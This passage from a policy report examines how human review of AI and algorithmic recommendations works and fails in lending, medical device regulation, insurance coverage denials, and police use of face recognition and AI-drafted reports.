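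People may be better at oversight than Green suggests. Green acknowledges some evidence for this, including that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught errors in an algorithm's scores. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, so they did not accept its recommendations automatically, though their review was far from reliable.

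Another reply is that bad working conditions explain many of the failures. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), understand the situation (epistemic access), act on their own judgment (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An officer with 72 seconds per file can't learn enough about most applicants. If that officer misses errors, the lender should blame the size of the queue before concluding that people can't review loans.

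The claim that oversight rules legitimize bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. Even weak review is an improvement if they would have run the same algorithms with no reviewer, but the rules did harm if they would not have used the algorithms at all. Experiments on reviewers can't show which would have happened, but Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in both cases. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a customer to show that its reviewers catch errors.

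### What improves review

Several obvious ways to improve human review of AI recommendations do little to make it more accurate. According to the literature summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent has made. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. A company that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have missed this lack of improvement in accuracy.

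Warnings about a model's accuracy seem to reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. Kokje and colleagues told 94 participants that a face-matching model was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate, or of unknown accuracy. The model was the same throughout and was right about 93 percent of the time. With the 70 percent label, participants were misled less by the model's wrong answers than with the 95 percent label, but they were less accurate when the model was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two labels.

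Having reviewers record their own judgment first looks more promising. Agudo and colleagues gave 150 Spanish participants three criminal cases, each with witness statements and a fictitious AI system's estimate of the defendant's guilt. In the third case, the estimate contradicted the witnesses. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the estimate first.

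Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong estimate and could confirm or modify it. Only 43.2 percent of them were then right, not significantly more than the 34.2 percent in the other group when it had the same choice. People who judged first also did worse when the AI was right. In the two cases where it was, 35.1 percent of them judged both correctly, compared with 63.2 percent of the people who saw its estimate first.

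Two other experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe were more encouraging. Green and Chen's participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

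A lender could protect the loan officer's first judgment by saving it. If it differed from the model's recommendation, the software could send the file to a second officer before the first could change their answer to match the model's. This would take more staff time, but only for those files.

Another approach is to show reviewers the evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having online workers check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where a fact-checking model was least confident. Workers were right 69.3 percent of the time without help and 73.3 percent of the time when they saw the model's search results and selected quotations.

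Showing workers the model's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised accuracy to about 85 percent on sentences where the model was right, but on sentences where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers with no help. Showing the evidence without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the model was right and did not lower it where the model was wrong.

Showing the model's confidence next to its verdict also led to over-reliance. This counts against telling radiologists how confident the system is, a safeguard suggested in the Radiological Society of North America's press release on the mammography experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

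The evidence-only screen resembles the lender's summary desk, but the workers at Google DeepMind saw verbatim quotations from web pages, while the lender's analyst sees a summary in the model's own words. A closer equivalent would be to show the analyst the relevant lines of the bank statement.

The benefit of showing evidence also faded, and was no longer significant when Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practiced workers. The full output, with verdict and confidence, made those workers less accurate than they were when working alone. An operator that tests its review screen once, with new staff, can't assume the result will hold a year later.

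Jain and colleagues also tried having people review only the sentences where the model was not confident, which were 15 percent of the total. The reviewers saw the evidence and decided by majority vote. Overall accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone. At that rate, the officer with 400 files would review about 58 and have around eight minutes for each. The method only works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because nobody reviews its confident answers. Anthropic's policy would not allow this method for loans, because it requires a person to review every recommendation.

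There is less evidence for inserting known errors into the material people review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting faults and measuring how many the reviewer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers with known-wrong cases, auditing cases where they agreed with the AI, and asking for written reasons whether they agree or disagree. Asking for reasons both ways would at least keep agreement from being the easier choice. These recommendations are proposals rather than trial results, so it is unclear how much planted errors improve review, though they are more clearly useful for measuring it.

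### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is easy to calculate, but a low one can mean either that the model is good or that reviewers aren't really checking its recommendations. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, the officials disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because the 3.2 percent covers all ratings, including low-risk ratings that may usually be right, and a prisoner can be at unusually high risk and still not reoffend.

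Suppose three lending offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 30. All three have a 3 percent override rate, but their results could be very different.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, hurried reviewers | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
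| Good model, careless reviewers | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. The code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues halved their requests for changes, which could reflect better code, justified trust or less attention. A high rate isn't necessarily good either, because reviewers may be rejecting sound advice.

Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating two rates: how often physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer, and how often physicians who were right resisted its wrong answer. Both were about 64 percent. A lender can't easily do the same, because it often doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. It finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but it usually never learns that an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

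Planted errors help because the lender knows the right answer in advance. Suppose the office with the poor model plants 20 obviously unjustified denials and its reviewers catch four, or 20 percent. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, and all 30 of their overrides were correct, the model made about 150 real errors. This estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample, and it will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

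*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate, on the principle that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. That principle is too strict over short periods, because a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in 100 files. But an officer who sees 400 files a day will see 2,000 in a five-day week, and the model will be wrong on about 20 of them. If the officer overrides none of those, the model's accuracy can't explain it.

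## Medicine: decision support and insurance coverage tools

US law regulated medical products by intended use long before AI companies wrote usage policies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that analyzes images of the retina is therefore a device if its maker intends it to detect eye disease, but not if its maker intends it only to unlock doors.

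### How FDA establishes intent

A maker can't avoid device law just by printing a disclaimer. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), usually cited as 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If a company labels its program "for reference only" while its salespeople tell hospitals that it can replace the radiologist on the night shift, FDA could use the sales pitch as evidence of an intended use that the label omits.

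Doctors may generally use a device for a purpose the FDA never authorized, which is called off-label use. But the device's maker generally may not sell it without approved labeling for all of its intended uses, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business legal group, explains. If the company promotes an off-label use, it shows that it intends that use, and it is then selling the device without the labeling the law requires.

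FDA's older definition of intended use suggested that a device maker who knew of a new use had to supply labeling for it. *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) changed the wording, and FDA no longer regards a firm as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use the device that way. Knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, such as a sales bonus for visiting clinics where the off-label use is common.

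There are good reasons to treat promoting an off-label use differently from knowing about it. The doctor who chooses the use owes the patient a duty of care and can lose their license. Companies also learn about off-label use from complaints and injury reports. If that knowledge alone could make the next sale illegal, the safest policy for a company would be to stop asking how customers use its product. Promotion is the company's own conduct, and the company can stop it while still learning how its product is used.

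The protection covers only health care providers, and only when they use devices that FDA has already authorized or exempted from review before sale. A distributor can also change a device's intended use. If it sells the device for a different purpose than the manufacturer intended, it must supply adequate labeling for the new purpose.

### The four criteria for decision support software

In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises clinicians. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

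The first two criteria cover the software's inputs. The software must not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing. It must work from the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, or from sources such as clinical guidelines. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is still a device.

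Under the third criterion, the software must support or make recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing their judgment. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. Under the fourth, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

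This last criterion is the closest thing in device law to the AI companies' rule that a model may be used to advise but not to decide. FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or corrupted data. FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A doctor who must act at once may not have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and FDA notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if the maker explains clearly how it works.

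These conditions apply to the product, so FDA can assess them before any doctor has used it. But a product can meet them even if its users ignore everything it shows them. If a doctor accepts each recommendation without reading the explanation, the software does not become a device unless other evidence shows that the maker intended that use. FDA says developers may need usability testing to show that their software permits independent review. At a public session in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such a test should show. The official also said that software built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

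### What the January 2026 revision changed

FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. The statute's four criteria stayed the same. The most important change is that FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The 2022 version required a list of options, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

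One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble, but it falls outside the policy if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because the doctor may not have time to consider the basis for the prediction. FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth in the revision, and officials said in March that a 24-hour prediction does not always put software outside the policy.

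FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington doesn't consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift, which is right in the narrow sense that single-answer software remains a device that FDA has chosen not to pursue. But the change affects human review, because a doctor shown a single antibiotic only has to agree with it instead of picking from five ranked options, and the experiments on physicians suggest that many will agree even when the answer is wrong. An analysis in National Law Review points out that FDA also hasn't said how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. Until it does, the developer will usually make that judgment first.

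### Did nH Predict guide coverage or decide it?

Medical device law barely covers the tools that insurers use to decide what to pay for, so disputes about those tools have mostly been about contracts. The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal government's health insurance for older people. nH Predict compares a patient in a nursing facility with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

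The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow its estimates under threat of dismissal. Potter also cites internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news outlet STAT, that set a target for 2023 to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days.

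UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different workflow, in which nH Predict is a "care support tool" that helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. Only they can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict.

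Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although it says they set the dates by their own clinical judgment. Suppose the program forecasts 17 days for one patient and 30 for another, and the coordinator schedules each review just before the forecast ends. The first patient's coverage could then end almost two weeks sooner, even if the physician who ends it never sees the forecast. A rule that only a doctor may deny coverage doesn't address the forecast's effect on when the review takes place.

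If the 1 percent target worked as alleged, it would matter more than the software's design. A coordinator judged on matching the forecast has a reason to refer patients for denial once the forecast period ends. The target would also be a clear case of drift, because it would turn estimates into limits.

### What the 90 percent figure means

The most quoted number in the case is a 90 percent "error rate". The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go unappealed. Patients probably appeal when their case is strong, so the error rate among those 9,980 could be much lower. The reversal rate also measures the insurer's final decisions, not the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts.

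High reversal rates are common across the industry. Potter reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover many insurers and kinds of care, so a 90 percent rate is weak evidence about one program. It is much better evidence that the review before denial was poor, at least in the cases patients appealed. In the example, 18 of the 20 appealed denials probably should not have gone out, unless the patients supplied new evidence on appeal.

 

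A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the reversals, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

### What the courts have decided

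No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The judge could compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether Medicare should have covered anyone's care.

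In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that would settle the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, what savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. The company did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. Excluding the code is sensible because it would be the same whether staff treated a forecast as a guide or as a limit.

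*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that customers overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. If the court accepts this theory, plaintiffs may not need to show that each denial was wrong. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to request class certification, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

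### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that a Cigna program called PxDx checked whether Cigna would pay for the tests or procedures on a claim, given the diagnosis. It passed mismatches to company doctors, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

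Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost services, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California, where a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025. Potter listed the case as pending in September 2026.

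If ProPublica's figures are right, qualified doctors with the authority to disagree signed every Cigna denial but did almost no review. The figures also suggest that AI providers shouldn't assume drift depends on persuasive AI, because doctors don't need to be convinced by a machine's reasoning to sign a batch of denials it has already sorted.

### State laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by requiring that a clinician decide whether to deny care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely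 on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's wording addresses batch denials better, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has arguably "made" each of them but has not reviewed any individually. Neither law sets a minimum time per case, so an insurer could still give its doctors far too many cases.

Neither law restricts approvals, and Anthropic's waiver likewise exempts favorable coverage decisions. This is reasonable for insurance because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer, which can protect itself, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment.

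These laws probably wouldn't have helped Lokken. The federal Medicare statute overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, which is also why most of the plaintiffs' claims failed. The federal Medicare agency regulates those plans, and it told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. A patient would still struggle to prove that an insurer had done this, because the denial letter comes from a doctor.

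### When less human review works

A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, known as MASAI, is good evidence that more review is not always the remedy, even though it would seem to help in the cases so far. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard or to screening in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

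Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The rates of false alarms were similar. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a stronger test is how many cancers turn up between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse.

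In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image, but the trial showed that a second reader was often unnecessary when a good system chose which images needed one. The radiologists may well have accepted some of the AI's mistakes, as radiologists in experiments do, but the benefits outweighed them. Requiring two human readers for every mammogram would have taken more of the radiologists' time and found fewer cancers.

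Utah has gone further, with less evidence. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier groups such as painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. The plan called for physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system worked alone. As evidence, Doctronic cited a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with clinicians doesn't show that patients had good results.

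Utah's approach is defensible because waiting for a doctor also has risks. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure medication. And if doctors approve nearly all routine renewals after a glance, their approval may add delay but little safety.

In both Utah and MASAI, someone decided openly which human checks to remove, and for which cases. Utah's regulators know that the system acts alone, so they can ask for its error rate and stop the pilot if that rate is too high. An insurer that says its doctors make the decisions has no reason to publish its system's error rate. These cases therefore support relaxing a review requirement where there is evidence for doing so, but not letting review lapse unannounced, because then nobody collects the evidence.

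### What a model provider can borrow

Objective intent would work well in a usage policy. A lender may write on its application that officers review every recommendation, but its advertisements, staffing and software are also evidence of what it intends. If the lender promises customers a decision in seconds and gives its officers an "accept all" button, the AI provider has good reason to think the lender intends them to approve recommendations with little review. The provider could ask for screenshots and marketing material before granting access, when it doesn't yet have to guess how carefully officers are reading.

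A provider could also borrow FDA's fourth criterion and require that an operator's product show the evidence behind each recommendation, flag missing information, and leave enough time to check. This would exclude products that make meaningful review impossible. As with medical software, it would not stop an officer from ignoring the information a well-designed product shows.

The off-label rule is a poor fit for AI providers. FDA can tolerate a device maker's knowledge of off-label use partly because an independent, licensed doctor chooses that use for a particular patient. A loan officer working through a queue has no comparable license at stake, and the employer who sets the pace profits from it. An AI provider that learns loan officers spend ten seconds on each review therefore has a weaker excuse for doing nothing than a device maker has. The concern about punishing knowledge still applies,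 because a provider that became liable for everything it learned would have a reason to stop checking how its product is used.

General-purpose models also lack a stated use backed by evidence, which is where device law starts. A device normally needs adequate directions, which eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines as directions that let a layperson use it safely for its intended purposes. Nobody could write such directions for everything a language model can do, or run a trial like MASAI for each use. Usage policies instead permit whatever they don't restrict, so most uses begin with no evidence behind them.

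An AI company can't inspect a hospital or make an insurer disclose its staff incentives unless a contract gives it that right. The patients suing UnitedHealth got as far as they did because their own contract with the insurer said who would make the decisions. A loan applicant has no such promise from the AI company, but the lender could make one.

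## Policing: face recognition leads and AI-written reports

Police departments that use face recognition usually treat a match as an investigative lead, not as grounds for an arrest. This policy resembles the AI companies' rule that a model may advise but not decide, and it fails in the same way if a detective makes an arrest on the match without investigating further.

To run a search, a detective uploads a still image, called the probe image, and the software returns the most similar photos in a database. The St. Louis system described in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) contains more than 250,000 mug shots. If one photo in 10,000 looked enough like a blurry probe image to pass for the same person, that database would hold about 25 lookalikes, all of them innocent of the crime if the culprit had never been arrested.

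### How a match shapes the photo lineup

Detectives often follow up a match by putting the person's photo in a lineup. A lineup is useful when police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as owning the getaway car, because the witness's choice is then separate evidence. But if software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, the witness may only be confirming the resemblance. Philip Mayor, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, calls this a "rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

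Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after a lineup of this kind. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. A detective ran a face recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask, and Gatlin was among the results. Under the local policy, such results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

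Officers then showed the guard six photos. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. A detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. When police filed their complaint, they had no other evidence and wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". A judge later watched the video of the lineup and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Gatlin spent part of his time in jail for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release.

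The detectives could say they hadn't relied on the match alone, because they also had a witness. A rule that only forbids arrests based "solely" on a match is easy to satisfy with evidence that the match itself produced.

### How often police skip the investigation

The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of those 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

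Those figures are counts of departments, not arrests, so they don't show how often an officer skips the investigation. The 23 departments weren't a random sample either. But even if all 17 departments with vague records had always followed the rule, 15 of the 40 would still have broken it.

The newspaper also counted eight people, seven of them Black, whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. One vendor, Clearview AI, says 3,100 US departments use the technology, so eight is a small number, but it is a minimum. Only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they used face recognition.

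Better software wouldn't have prevented every case. The software correctly identified Jason Vernau, who spent three days in custody in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 check. He was in the bank's video because he had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check there the same day. Police never compared the time of his transaction with the time of the fraud. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

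### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a store. Face recognition software had matched an image from the store's security video to his driver's license photo, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video had then picked him from a lineup. Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 by changing its rules and paying him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

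The settlement is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Its most important term closes the gap in the "solely" rule by barring Detroit police from seeking a warrant or making an arrest based only on a match and a lineup identification. They also need reliable evidence independent of both, such as DNA or phone location data. They must have an independent basis for suspecting someone before showing that person's photo to a witness.

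Other terms make the lineup fairer. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, the officer running the lineup must not know which photo is the suspect's, and nobody may tell the witness about the face recognition match. The witness sees one photo at a time, which makes it harder to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. The witness also records how confident they are.

Detroit also documents each lead on a form. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on the lead, and two commanders must approve any arrest that follows. The form lists flaws in the probe image and the number of other photos of the matched person in the database. If the database holds six photos of a man and the software picked out only one, the other five count against the match. Prosecutors receive the form if they file charges, so defense lawyers may get it too.

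Detroit police may now run face recognition searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so a theft like the one in Williams' case would not qualify. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a match, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls these the best practices in the country, though the ACLU negotiated them and still considers any police use of the technology deeply problematic. They are easier to check than "meaningful review" because an auditor can see whether the form names any other evidence. However, the weekly reports to Detroit's police board must count searches and leads but need not count the leads that turned out to be wrong. The court's power to enforce the settlement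 also ends in June 2028.

### Cases since the Detroit settlement

Detroit's rules don't apply in New York, where police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness in April 2025 after a face recognition search. Williams, who is 6 feet 2, said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and prosecutors continued the case for a time after his lawyers told them they had evidence that he was elsewhere. His lawyers at the Legal Aid Society count seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition over five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The city's inspector general for the police reported in November 2026 that the department largely complied with the local disclosure law but had weaknesses in its face recognition policies and procedures.

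Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to identify a Tennessee woman as a suspect in a bank fraud case, and she spent about six months in jail in 2025 before the charges were dismissed. The Daily Record (2026) reports that Fargo police said they had taken further investigative steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges. If they did, requiring evidence beyond a face recognition match isn't enough when the additional evidence is weak.

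British police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know the rule that a face recognition match is intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian. The inspectors found heavy reliance on matches in only a small number of cases. Training might teach investigators the rule, but it wouldn't have helped in St. Louis, where the detective admitted in court that his method was unreliable.

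### New Orleans: limited searches and live alerts

New Orleans had stricter rules than most cities. A 2022 ordinance allowed police to use face recognition to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general "surveillance tool". Officers had to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on any match. The department then had to report its searches to the city council.

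From early 2023, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. Its network included more than 200 face recognition cameras, mostly outside businesses. When a camera matched a passerby to someone on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* revealed the arrangement in May 2025.

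Officers had a reason to prefer the alerts. Investigators complained that the official process was slow and often found nothing, and records showed it had helped in only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, but nobody had tracked how many alerts were wrong, so these counts don't show that the live system was accurate. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, and none of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

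The council therefore couldn't have discovered the practice from the reports it had required. The newspaper began asking for records in February 2025, and a police captain flagged the alerts during an internal review. On April 8, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were legal.

Some officials argued that police had not broken the ordinance, because a private group ran the searches and only passed on tips. The district attorney compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of her window and reports a crime. That comparison fits tips Lagarde sends unprompted, but officers also asked him for help. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent him still images, and Project NOLA found a clearer view of the man's face and a possible name. The detective confirmed the match from the man's appearance and tattoos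 on social media and got a warrant. The cameras then located the man.

The detective in that case corroborated the match, unlike the police in St. Louis. But the police report didn't mention face recognition or the live alerts, so a defense lawyer reading it would not have known to question them.

A live alert may be no riskier than an ordinary search if police already have a warrant, because they only need to confirm that they have found the right person, and checking an identity card may be enough. The risk is greater without a warrant. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde said that he also tracks some people on his own initiative because they seem to be involved in serious crime. An officer who gets an alert about one of them has little time to investigate before the person walks away.

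During the pause, Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on locations to police by phone, text and email. In December 2025, Lagarde described these as "unsolicited" tips. That month, Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that officers could again watch the cameras remotely, but without the automatic alerts. A proposal to legalize live face recognition had stalled in the council, so the 2022 rules remained in force.

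In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an ACLU article, Stanley (2026) cites emails in which officers were still sending photos of suspects to Project NOLA in November 2025. The researcher who obtained the emails filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying the requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026, but the researcher had received no records after November.

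The department's reading would make the ordinance nearly worthless, because officers could avoid every condition by asking someone else to run the search. Officers in Austin and San Francisco had already gotten around local bans by asking neighboring police forces to run searches for them. A provider's policy has the same weakness if it covers only what customers do with their own accounts.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

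AI can also affect what police write after an arrest. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes an officer's body-camera audio and uses an OpenAI language model, supplied through Microsoft's cloud, to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer must fill in marked gaps, correct mistakes and sign off on the report before submitting it.

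The signature matters because prosecutors use police reports when deciding on charges, and an officer may reread one before testifying months later. If the officer signs without reading, the model has written the official account. Police in Heber City, Utah, reported that software of this kind wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, after the camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A sentence that attributes a threat to the wrong brother would be much easier to miss than that error.

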